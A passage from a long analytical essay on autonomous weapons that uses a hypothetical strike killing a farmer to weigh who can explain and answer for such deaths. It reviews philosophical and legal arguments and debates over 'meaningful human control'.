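| International criminal trial | Nobody | Probably nobody, unless the officer knew the profile was wrong | The commander, if the attack was criminal and the commander had the required knowledge |
| Command responsibility | Nobody | Nobody, unless the officer committed a crime | The commander's superiors, if the commander committed a crime that they knew or should have known about |
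| Military discipline | Nobody | The officer and the colleague | The commander, if the launch broke orders or rules |
| State responsibility | Probably not the state, if it took reasonable care | The state, if the mistakes breached its duty to take precautions | The state, if the launch was unlawful |
| Manufacturer liability | The manufacturer, if the sensor was defective and a court would hear the case | Probably nobody, unless the design encouraged the mistake | Probably nobody, if the manufacturer disclosed the error rate |
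| War torts | The state | The state | The state |

The family gets the clearest answer when the cause is the wrong target profile, because two people made mistakes and both can explain themselves. But the inquiry should also look at the software's menu. If the two profiles were called "HVY-TRK-2" and "HVY-LCH-2" and appeared next to each other, a finding of "operator error" would put all the blame on the officer and protect whoever designed the menu.

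An accepted error rate is the hardest explanation to argue over, because nobody made a mistake in the ordinary sense. The commander can say what the attack was meant to achieve and why that seemed worth the loss of two farm trucks. The family can reply that the commander could have waited until night, when the road was empty. The launch may have been unlawful if waiting was feasible; otherwise, the family may have heard an honest justification that they will never accept.

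In the sensor-fault case, the family gets the most complete causal explanation but may have nobody to blame, and the compensation would depend on a treaty that doesn't yet exist. The finding could still matter a great deal to other families. If the army launched more of these weapons without checking their heat sensors and another driver died, it could no longer call the fault unforeseeable, and the commander would have to explain why the first report hadn't led to checks.

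## Can one explanation satisfy people with different values?

Members of a family may accept everything an inquiry found about a relative's death and still disagree about whether anyone has explained it. In a hypothetical strike where no facts are disputed, rocket launchers hidden along a farm road have been firing across a border at a town. A commander on the town's side sends an autonomous weapon to search the road for two hours after dawn. The commander knows that the weapon attacks 2% of the farm trucks it encounters and expects it to encounter about 50, so it is likely to hit about one. The weapon destroys three launchers and a truck carrying irrigation pipes, killing the farmer driving it.

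Investigators replay the attack and find that the pipes and the warm engine pushed the truck's score above the threshold. Tests confirm that this explanation is faithful. The army sends the family everything the investigators found.

### Five relatives, five questions

The farmer's cousin, a nurse, judges by outcomes. She asks whether fewer people would have died if drone pilots had chosen the targets, so an error rate of 2% means little to her until she knows the rate for pilots. She also asks what the army will change so that the weapon doesn't strike the next truck carrying pipes.

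His wife believes that only a person may decide to kill someone, and only for a reason. She asks who looked at her husband's truck and decided to attack it, but nobody did, and the findings she was given are about pipes and a threshold.

His aunt, a lawyer, wants proof that the army followed the rules. She asks for the commander's estimate of civilian harm, dated before the launch. She also wants to know whether the commander could have waited until night, when the road was empty.

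The victim's father may never read the pages about the software. He wants someone responsible to visit him, admit that they killed his son, and apologise.

His brother thinks the commander's country started an unjust war. He doesn't care whether the weapon worked as designed, because he thinks the army had no right to attack the launchers either.

Some of these demands conflict, so a longer document wouldn't necessarily help. If the army announced that its next software version would hit half as many farm trucks, the cousin might be relieved, but the brother would take it to mean that the enemy was getting a better weapon. A comparison showing that pilots kill more farmers could reassure the cousin but insult the father. The army's lawyers might advise against an apology because the aunt could quote it in court.

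### Which outcomes count?

The answer to the cousin's question depends on what she compares the weapon with. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* defends the roboticist Ronald Arkin's standard that a robot needs only to behave better than the average human soldier. Arkin's evidence comes mainly from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

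Christof Heyns, a law professor and the UN's former expert on unlawful killings, wanted a stricter standard. Heyns (2017) points out that people expect more skill from a medical specialist than from a general practitioner, and more safety from airlines than from drivers. Soldiers also tend to be treated leniently when they make mistakes, because the people judging them are often soldiers too. If weapons only had to match soldiers, they would be judged just as leniently.

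Machines may make some kinds of mistake less often than soldiers do. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins distinguish three kinds: factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun; practical mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as firing too late because of tiredness; and mistakes in moral judgement. A weapon with no moral judgement could still follow the rules of war more closely overall than a soldier by making fewer factual and practical mistakes. The attack on the farmer's truck was a factual mistake, so better sensors might have prevented it.

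Even perfect data might not settle the cousin's question. Suppose the army compares the weapon with piloted drones over 100 similar missions:

| | Autonomous weapon | Piloted drones |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | 300 | 200 |
| Farmers killed by mistake | 100 | 80 |
| Townspeople killed by the 100 extra launchers that escape | 0 | 50 |
| Total deaths in the last two rows | 100 | 130 |

The autonomous weapon causes fewer deaths in total and kills fewer farmers for each launcher it destroys, but it kills 20 more farmers overall. The army could tell the town that the weapon saves lives, and the farmers could reply that it has made their road more dangerous. Both would be telling the truth.

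Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons by asking whether they shift risk fairly from some people to others, rather than simply adding up deaths. In this example, the weapon shifts risk from people on the commander's side of the border to people on the other side. The cousin might accept that if both groups counted equally in the commander's decision, but she can't learn from the table whether they did.

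### Can a machine have a reason to kill?

The wife's view has defenders in law and philosophy. Peter Asaro argues, in work that Heyns discusses, that the law of war implicitly requires a person to deliberate before using lethal force. People have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they can't give a machine that authority. On this view, a killing that nobody deliberated about is arbitrary even if the victim was a lawful target.

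Skerker and colleagues report that Asaro, drawing a comparison with courts, thinks the right to due process is essentially a right to question the rules, and whether they fit the case, by appealing to human understanding. Even if a program always reached the same verdict as a good judge, the accused would have no one to persuade.

Heyns also argues that whoever programs or launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance and in the abstract to kill people, without knowing the circumstances in which the weapon will attack. He compares this with a mandatory death penalty, in which a legislature decides that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die. Human rights bodies object to such laws because they prevent judges from considering the circumstances of each case.

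A soldier can also decide against an attack that the law allows. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who caught up with a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. An autonomous weapon set to attack every lawful target would remove that chance of mercy.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a computer could follow. The second is that machines can't act for reasons, which would be an objection even if a weapon made moral choices as well as people do. On one common view, acting for a reason requires having beliefs and desires, and on another it requires treating some fact as counting in favour of what one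 does. Purves and colleagues think machines can't do either.

They support the second objection with the example of a soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a particular race, but who obeys every order and attacks only lawful targets. Most people would still think it was wrong in some way to send him to war. This suggests that the reasons behind a killing matter as well as the result, and a machine has no motives, good or bad.

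If this is correct, the investigators' findings can't answer the wife's question, no matter how detailed they are. The pipes were a cause of the attack, but the machine had no reason for it that anyone could give her.

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped develop this argument, concede that a weapon that can't act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either, whereas some soldiers kill from hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) concludes that armies should prefer a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason to ordinary soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Human soldiers would be preferable only if they were ideal. Simpson (2024) goes further and calls the original argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*.

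Purves and colleagues also don't support an absolute ban. They think the lack of reasons counts strongly against using these weapons, but that a large enough improvement over human soldiers could outweigh it. The wife might accept that as an argument about policy and still say that nobody had a reason to kill her husband.

### Do the commander's reasons reach the farmer?

The obvious reply to her is that the commander had a reason to send the weapon, which was to destroy launchers on that road that were killing people in the town. Soldiers often attack people they know only as members of a category. A rifleman who fires at an enemy patrol, for example, may know nothing about the men in it except their uniforms. Heyns accepts that the law of war allows this, and that commanders need not show that each person they target poses an immediate threat.

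The commander's reason for attacking a launcher does apply to each member of its crew. They were operating the launcher that made the attack permissible, and the commander could tell their families so without knowing any of their names.

The farmer was not operating a launcher, so the reason for attacking launchers did not apply to him. The commander's second reason was that destroying the launchers seemed worth the loss of about one farm truck. That reason applies to the farmer, but only as one of about 50 drivers whom the commander exposed to the same risk. The pipes distinguished him from the other drivers, and nobody thinks carrying pipes is a reason to kill someone.

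A pilot who made the same mistake would at least have had a belief about the target that the family could challenge, as Colonel Klein did at Kunduz. It is unclear how much this would help the wife. The pilot might have looked at the truck for two seconds, and hearing a bad reason might hurt her more than hearing none.

The commander's reason can also fail to apply to someone who does belong to the category. Suppose a launcher's crew has climbed down and is waving a white cloth. They matched the description when the commander chose it at dawn, but they are now surrendering and the law protects them. Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty is most convincing here, because a general decision made earlier can't take account of the surrender. It is less convincing about the farmer, because a judge decides what a person deserves and no one claims that the farmer deserved anything.

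A commander's reasons therefore apply to more of the possible targets in some launches than in others. If the commander had watched three launchers drive into an empty field and released the weapon over that field for five minutes, the reasons for the launch would have applied to nearly everything the weapon could hit. When the weapon is released over a public road for two hours, they apply to much less. Heyns's position allows for this distinction, because he requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot.

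Skerker and colleagues have different grounds for rejecting the idea that the commander's reasons are enough. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight. On their account, soldiers who enlist give up their right not to be attacked by enemies who can understand what it means to take a life, but keep that right against any other attacker. A commander can't pass the permission to attack to a machine, much as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's tax records can't send them to another firm. An army that attacked with trained dogs or children would wrong its enemies for the same reason, even if it hit only soldiers.

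Critics reply that if the weapon is simple, it is only a tool and the commander does the killing. If it can follow the rules of war as well as a soldier, they say, it may be a moral agent to whom soldiers could give that permission. Skerker and colleagues agree about simple weapons, but their argument concerns advanced machines, which they think could follow the rules without ever valuing their own lives or fearing death.

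That concession matters for the farmer's family, because a weapon that compares trucks with a target profile looks much more like a tool than an agent. On this view the commander killed the farmer, and the family knows whom to question. The other half of the argument concerns what a machine understands, not how well it performs, so more capable software wouldn't easily change it. The Gradient's article on punishing robots argues that useful military robots will have to interpret and respond to human blame, but a machine might well learn to do that without grasping why a death matters.

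### Does the method of killing offend dignity?

People who share the wife's view often express it in terms of human dignity. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) lists Asaro, Human Rights Watch, Heyns and several governments among those who have cited dignity in arguing against these weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes, and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. Heyns thinks dignity requires treating each person as a separate and irreplaceable individual. He also worries about the attacker's own citizens, because the army kills in their name without anyone making the moral choice.

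Chengeta's *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* draws on ubuntu, a southern African idea that Heyns translates as "I am because we are". If people owe their humanity partly to their relations with others, a killing with no person behind it does damage that technical findings can't repair. The father's wish for a visit makes sense on this view, because he would at least meet a person.

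The usual reply is that war has never respected dignity in this way. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who finds no tradition of giving enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". Soldiers who fire a shell from 20 kilometres away don't treat its victims as irreplaceable individuals either. Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons but warns campaigners against relying on dignity alone, because the word has several meanings and other weapons also violate dignity.

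The comparison with artillery weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading, although someone could accept the comparison and conclude that much artillery fire is degrading too. Either way, if the wrong lies in how the farmer died, as the dignity argument holds, the army can acknowledge that wrong but can't undo it with a good explanation.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

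Democracies have long had to justify rules to people with different values. The American philosopher John Rawls developed one approach, called public reason. Under this approach, those who exercise power over others should justify what they do on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or personal morality. An atheist can fairly object to a law that rests only on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true.

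Some philosophers want to apply this test to automated decisions in lending, housing and policing. A bank that rejects a loan would have to defend both its facts, such as how well the model predicts, and its values, such as which errors it tolerates. Saying only that a neural network produced the answer would fail the test. But the bank might not need to explain every calculation, because the goals people gave the system are sometimes more important than how it pursues them.

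Public reason also limits which complaints are justified. Tenants whose religion a landlord used to favour can't object when new software ends that preference, because it never had a basis that others could accept. The farmer's relatives could demand that the weapon spare civilians, but not that it spare only people of their own faith.

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure uses public reason to answer people who say that human minds are black boxes too. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, but courts compensate for this by making judges publish their reasons and letting others appeal against them. An army could do something similar for a weapon by making the commander write down reasons before the launch and letting an outsider challenge them.

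Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher, argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to be able to speak up for themselves. They need to know the rules that institutions apply to them so that they can plan their lives and object to mistakes. The farmer can no longer do either, but his neighbours could if someone told them that carrying long pipes on a truck is dangerous and gave them an office to complain to.

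Seth Lazar, who writes about the legitimacy of power, focuses on the community rather than the individual. He argues that people who govern with the help of algorithms owe explanations to the public, which has to judge whether they are using their power properly. For the strike on the road, the commander's own public has the clearest claim to such an explanation. Its parliament could ask why the army chose an unsupervised weapon and how many farmers the army expected to kill. The farmer's family would benefit only if those politicians cared about people across the border.

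### When the explanation goes to the enemy

Theories of public reason usually assume that people live under the same institutions and will have to go on living together. The farmer's relatives have no vote in the commander's country and probably no access to its courts. They also disagree with the commander about what counts as a benefit. The commander weighs the farmer's life against a military advantage, but the farmer's brother sees that advantage as a further harm because it helps his enemy win.

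People with different values might still share some narrower common ground. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that a moral duty binds people only if each could imagine swapping places with the other and would still accept it. They are writing about decision-support systems. A bank employee who approves an AI's recommendation only because "the AI said so" has no reasons to share with the loan applicant, and explanations can help by giving the employee reasons to accept or reject the recommendation. A machine can't take part in this exchange because it can't become the applicant.

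Enemies can apply the same test even though they aren't fellow citizens. Suppose the commander's own army hid launchers along a farm road in its own country. The commander should be able to agree that the enemy may search that road with a weapon that attacks 2% of farm trucks. If the commander would call that a crime, the justification offered to the farmer's family fails. The test is weaker when only one side has autonomous weapons, because a commander can easily accept a risk that the enemy cannot impose.

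The law of war already works partly in this way. It applies the same rules to both sides, whichever is right about the war. Skerker and colleagues explain why civilians might accept such rules. People want their own army to be able to protect them, and no army can fight without endangering some civilians, so they have reason to accept a limit on civilian harm that binds both sides equally. Skerker and colleagues apply this reasoning only to armies that follow the rules and represent basically just states. The brother would say that the commander's country is not basically just.

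The law of war is most useful to the aunt as a minimum standard she shares with the commander's lawyers. Both sides can argue about the same treaty articles and ask for the same documents, but they might still disagree once they have the facts. She could say that a weapon expected to attack a civilian truck fails the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets, while the lawyers could treat the expected mistake as a risk to weigh against the military advantage.

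The other relatives get less from it. The law doesn't require an army to choose the weapon that causes the fewest deaths overall, so the cousin may find that a lawful launch was still the worse option. The wife believes that a person must consider each victim, but the law doesn't clearly say so. It doesn't give the father an apology after a lawful strike, and the legal claims to truth and remedy described earlier don't guarantee him one. The law also doesn't answer the brother's question, which is why it binds both sides.

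### What surveys ask

Pollsters have asked the public whether armies should use autonomous weapons, but have rarely asked what people would want to know after a strike. In December 2018, Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It found 61% opposed the weapons, 22% supported them and 17% were unsure. Among opponents, who could give more than one reason, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill and 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. A second Ipsos poll two years later found about the same level of opposition.

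Those answers suggest that many people share the wife's concern, and that many want someone to answer for a death. They don't show what would count as answering for it. A respondent worried about accountability might want a trial, an apology or just the name of the person responsible.

Opinions also change with the question. In a 2016 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to use autonomous weapons if the weapons would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them if other countries were doing so. Skerker and colleagues note that Sparrow uses polls as evidence that these weapons are wrong in themselves. They don't dismiss the polls, but they want to examine the feelings behind the answers before treating the polls as decisive.

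Researchers have more often asked soldiers whether they would follow a machine's advice than what they would want explained. In the experiment with Israeli personnel described earlier, detailed information changed which strikes soldiers approved. That result doesn't establish which details they would have chosen, or what they would want to tell a victim's family afterwards.

Researchers have hardly ever asked survivors of strikes about explanations of autonomous weapons. The closest evidence comes from ordinary air strikes. In 2015, a Dutch bomb destroyed a weapons factory in Hawija, Iraq, and devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. PAX and Utrecht University later interviewed more than a hundred affected civilians, many of whom wanted compensation and an apology. People had chosen that target, so the interviews can't show whether survivors would ask for something different if a machine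 had chosen it.

A better study could describe the same strike to people in a conflict zone, telling them at random that either a pilot or an autonomous weapon chose the target. It could also vary at random whether they received a technical cause, a commander's reasons or an apology. If people wanted the same response whether a pilot or a weapon made the choice, that would weaken the claim that autonomous weapons create a special need for explanation. Researchers would have to take care with bereaved people, and people might not answer a foreign interviewer frankly during a war.

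### What more information could change

Some of the family's disagreements would shrink with better evidence, and others would remain after the last file was open.

| Question | Could more information settle it? |
|---|---|
| Would pilots have killed fewer farmers? | Largely, with fair tests of both on the same roads |
| Did the commander weigh the risk before the launch? | Yes, if honest records exist |
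| Could the commander have waited until night? | Partly, because nobody can be sure what the launchers would have done |
| Does the army mean its apology? | Partly, by what it does afterwards |
| How many farmers may an army risk to protect a town? | No, although the numbers would make the choice clearer |
| Must a person consider each target before an attack? | No |
| Is the war just? | Only where people disagree about what happened, such as who attacked first |

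Evidence can still affect how much a disagreement about values matters in practice. If fair tests showed that the weapon killed more people than pilots did, the cousin and the wife could both oppose it without agreeing on why. If it killed fewer, they would have to decide whether saving lives could justify using it, a question on which Heyns disagrees with Purves and colleagues. Heyns would prohibit a fully autonomous weapon even if it chose targets better than people do, which means accepting some deaths that the weapon would have prevented. For Purves and colleagues, saving enough lives would outweigh their objection, but they don't say how many would be enough. Someone might ask the wife how many other farmers' lives a human decision is worth, and she could reasonably reply that the army should have to answer that first.

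## Does meaningful human control make these decisions explainable?

The farmer's wife wanted a person to have considered her husband before the attack. Since 2013, campaigners and governments have discussed a similar demand, called "meaningful human control", that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. It seems that a person who controls an attack should be able to explain it. Whether they can depends on what they control, which might be the attack on one truck or only the weapon's launch.

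### A phrase that opponents could share

In March 2013, a British minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had written in its 2011 doctrine that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the aircraft's control system properly applied the law of war. The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out the conflict in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

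The group set three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators and planners must have information about the area, the mission, the likely effects, and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Setting a mission's parameters in advance was "clearly not sufficient". Under this original version, control includes explaining to the operator, before the attack, why the target was suggested.

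In 2014, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, noted that people were leaving "over individual attacks" off the end of "meaningful human control", so it was no longer clear whether they meant control over weapons, the selection of targets, or each attack. At the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons that May, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Others used the shorter phrase, which could mean something looser. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that different actors were using its words in different ways.

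That looseness helped the phrase succeed. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase with "constructive ambiguity". People can understand it without technical knowledge, and diplomats can discuss how much control to require without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. By 2018, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had accepted that people should stay involved to some extent, although China complained that the concept was too general.

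Governments with opposed aims could agree on "meaningful human control" because the phrase fits opposite policies. Human Rights Watch (2016) wants people to control individual attacks, not just whole operations, and thinks only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. The Dutch government held that commanders can exercise control when they plan the mission, which would allow a weapon to choose its own targets afterwards. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) calls the strictest versions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise". UN experts now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as a later version of the same idea.

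### Three accounts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) looked for a definition of meaningful human control that fits how soldiers already fight. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and many missiles can't be recalled. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had proposed requiring commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a quick way to call off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without full awareness since at least the catapult, and with weapons they couldn't call back since they first threw rocks.

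One account of meaningful human control has three components. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their actions are lawful. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained the people who use it, so that they can control it effectively.

To show what this excludes, they describe someone in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A person fires the weapon, but if a victim's family asked why, that person could truthfully say only that the light had come on.

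Horowitz and Scharre leave open how much a commander has to know about the target. Someone who launches a Harpy knows what kind of radar it will attack but not which one.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions into two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If its users would hold fire when children are present, the presence of children has to change how the system behaves. Good results don't prove that a system is tracking these reasons. The paper describes a program that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

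Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This person needn't be present at the attack. People trace a drunk driver's crash back to the decision to drink, even if the driver couldn't control the car at the moment of the crash. They might similarly trace a death to a commander who launched a weapon hours earlier.

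For meaningful human control, the same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. If a strike killed people, an inquiry could question both groups and put together a full explanation. But nobody could have given that explanation before the launch, so nobody would have been in a position to prevent the deaths.

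Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human controlling a weapon three functions: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon is about to make a mistake, to ensure that someone can be held accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They then borrow a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from a person finding and selecting every target to a weapon selecting and attacking targets alone after launch.

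By default, they would require one of the two highest levels of human control, in which a person selects the target, with or without suggestions from a program. States could agree on exceptions. For a target identified during planning, a person might only have to approve the program's selection. For guns that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, a supervisor with a veto might be enough. They would allow no exception for a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no one involved after launch.

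They also want designers to give operators understandable information about the data the machine is processing and the reasons for its suggestions. In a footnote, they warn that these explanations should be used to help the person choose, not to legitimise autonomous targeting in general. In 2019, they thought deep neural networks mostly couldn't meet the requirement for understandable information, so weapons that relied on such networks couldn't be under meaningful control.

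That conclusion is too strict for some decision-support systems. An analyst can sometimes check a target without any explanation of the software, as in the earlier example of the sharper photograph.

### What each level lets someone explain

The five levels differ in what the person involved could truthfully tell an inquiry or a family.

| Level of control | What the person could explain | What the person couldn't explain |
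|---|---|---|
| A person finds and selects the target | Why they attacked this truck | Little, if they remember and are honest |
| A program lists targets and a person chooses | Why they chose this truck from the list | Why the program listed it |
| A program selects a target and a person approves | Why they agreed | Why the program selected it |
| A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Why they didn't stop it | Why this truck was worth attacking, unless they had time to judge |
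| A person sets the profile, area and time | Why they launched the weapon | Why it attacked this truck and not another that also matched |

A person who approves an attack can give a useful explanation of it even when the decision was wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately acknowledged the decision to the commander and took responsibility for it.

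The reasons were mistaken, but investigators could examine each of them. The snipers could say what they had seen, and Ramos could say how much weight the intercepts had carried and what effect twenty hours of fighting might have had. If a program had reported the movement, investigators would have had to reconstruct the program's role from records, but they could still have asked Ramos why its report was convincing.

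When a weapon attacks unless its supervisor stops it, the supervisor can explain why they didn't stop it. "I looked at the truck and agreed that it was a launcher" is almost as informative as an explanation from someone who approved the attack. "I had three seconds and didn't notice" explains why nobody intervened, but gives no reason for the attack. The log might look the same in both cases, because the supervisor pressed nothing. This matters little when a ship's gun shoots down missiles, which carry no people, but it matters a great deal if the same arrangement is used against vehicles, because the families of those killed may ask why they were attacked.

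A commander who sets only a target profile, an area and a time can explain those choices. A victim's family learns more from that explanation if the choices tightly limited what the weapon could hit. A gunner whose missile locks on to one tank before launch can explain why they chose that tank, even though they can't recall the missile.

### When control is only nominal

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that without a clear definition, meaningful human control might become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". A government could claim after a strike that the weapon had been under meaningful control, and nobody could disprove it. The detailed accounts reduce this problem but don't remove it. An inquiry can check whether a person approved a target or whether anyone had read the test report, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people may disagree about whose reasons a weapon should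 track.

Another objection is that approval can be a formality. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that time pressure may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". The automation bias experiments described earlier give some support to this worry.

Tracking suggests a way to test whether analysts' stated reasons explain their approvals. During exercises, an army could secretly mix known false targets into an analyst's list. Suppose analysts approve 98% of the real targets and 95% of the false ones. Their approvals hardly depend on whether the target is real, so when one of them says "I approved it because it was a launcher", the statement may be sincere but explains very little. If they approve only 5% of the false targets and still approve 98% of the real ones, their reasons deserve much more weight. The army would have to run the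 test at the pace of real operations, since an analyst who has ten minutes in an exercise may have thirty seconds in a war.

Speed and jamming can remove human control altogether. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control relies on communications links that an enemy will try to break, and that control slows down forces trying to decide faster than their opponents. They would replace control with command, treating machines as subordinates under "mission command", a doctrine in which a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They dismiss the accountability gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment.

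Such a chain exists, but perhaps no one in it understood both the weapon and their own responsibility for it, as the case of the programmers and commanders illustrates. The comparison with subordinates also fails after a mistake, because a commander can ask a lieutenant who misread an order what they thought it meant, but can't ask a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list mutual trust as a principle of mission command that doesn't apply to machines, and shared understanding as one that applies only in part.

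They also say it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. The Harpy seems to qualify under the US Defense Department definition they cite. Explaining attacks by such weapons is therefore a less theoretical problem than they suggest.

### Does the work change the person?

Even an operator with enough time and a working link may not exercise independent judgement. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Schwarz argues that the operator is one part of a system of sensors, networks and screens, which influences what the operator notices and which actions seem available. Schwarz rejects the common view of a weapon as a neutral tool that its user directs at will.

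Schwarz gives the example of ATLAS, a US Army targeting programme for ground vehicles, which was meant to let crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. It gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. Formally, this is one of the highest levels of control, but the operator starts with objects a machine has already singled out and works at a pace the machine sets.

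Schwarz argues that such systems limit people's capacity for moral judgement by restricting what they can take in, what they can know about how the software works, and how much time they have. Over time, operators may come to reason in the system's terms. If asked why they approved an attack, they might say that the vehicle had a high score and was inside the zone, and believe these were their own reasons. Adding another approval step wouldn't help, because the next person would see the same screen.

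Schwarz's later work is more pessimistic. Schwarz writes in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" in armed forces saturated with technology. In the 2026 essay on responsibility discussed earlier, Schwarz complains that researchers focus mostly on legal compliance and "responsibility by design".

This is a serious argument, but it rests mainly on the philosophy of technology and on descriptions of military programmes. To show that the software weakened operators' moral judgement, researchers would have to follow the same operators for years. Soldiers reasoned in broad categories, such as "enemy combatant", long before computers supplied them. The experiment with Israeli personnel suggests that the content of a display matters, since more detailed information led to more thoughtful evaluations.

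Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, share Schwarz's view of what is at stake. They mention the old problem of the "naked soldier", an enemy whom a sniper could lawfully shoot but who is bathing or enjoying the sun. A person might see a reason to hold fire, as Stigler did when he spared the bomber. They are more hopeful than Schwarz that armies can train this sensitivity and that commanders can use it to decide when to trust a machine.

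### Making the launch explain more

In a 2026 article, Wood defends weapons that nobody can influence after launch, provided that people set tight enough limits beforehand. He uses the example of a thermostat that learns to keep his office comfortable. One day it lowers the temperature because he is wearing a thick sweater, but a colleague with a medical condition that makes cold dangerous is about to visit. The thermostat can't respond to this reason to keep the room warm, but Wood thinks it is still under his control and that he is at fault for forgetting about his colleague. He argues that a weapon used in this way extends its user's will, whereas other systems take over decisions that the user has given up.

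The example works because Wood could have remembered the visit, whereas a commander can't remember a truck that arrives after the launch. The decision to launch therefore explains a strike well only if the scene is still roughly as the commander considered it.

A simple model shows how limits on area, time and target type help. Suppose r new vehicles enter an area each hour, at random and independently, and a share m of them match the target profile, rightly or wrongly. If the weapon runs for t hours and attacks every match, the chance that it attacks at least one vehicle the commander never saw is

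1 − e^(−rmt)

where e is about 2.718. The vehicle counts below are made up:

| Area and target profile | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Field with one new vehicle every two hours; any vehicle matches | 4% | 63% |
| Road with 25 new vehicles an hour; any vehicle matches | 88% | Almost 100% |
| The same road; one vehicle in 50 matches | 4% | 63% |

Narrowing the weapon's target profile on the road would help as much as moving the weapon to the field. With either change, the weapon probably wouldn't attack anything the commander hadn't already seen within five minutes, but after two hours the commander would probably have to explain an attack on a vehicle they had never seen.

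Wood and Rebera add that the limits should depend on the commander as well as the place. By default, they would not use an opaque system. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with tiredness and overload, and would allow such a system mainly when its user would otherwise have too little judgement left for other decisions. Their example is a commander facing threats on several fronts, who might let a system intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on the rest. The less she knows about the system, the tighter the limits should be, and she shouldn't use it without a minimal understanding of its mistakes. Explanations can help her set the limits, but she still has to choose them herself.

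This gives the commander an honest reason for delegating. The reason would persuade most people if the system shot down missiles, but "I had too many other decisions to make" would sound much worse, even if true, after the system killed a farmer. The approach also relies on exhausted people noticing how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera suggest that institutional rules can act as a check. For example, an army could limit the length of missions before a battle begins.

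Limits are also more useful to an inquiry if someone has written down the reasons for them. Hepworth and colleagues describe a proposal by Devitt (2023) in which a commander would specify beforehand what a weapon may do in a range of situations. It is modelled on the documents in which patients state in advance what treatment they would accept. After a strike in a jammed area, investigators could compare the commander's document with what happened, even if the weapon had sent nothing back.

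### Judging control by its effects

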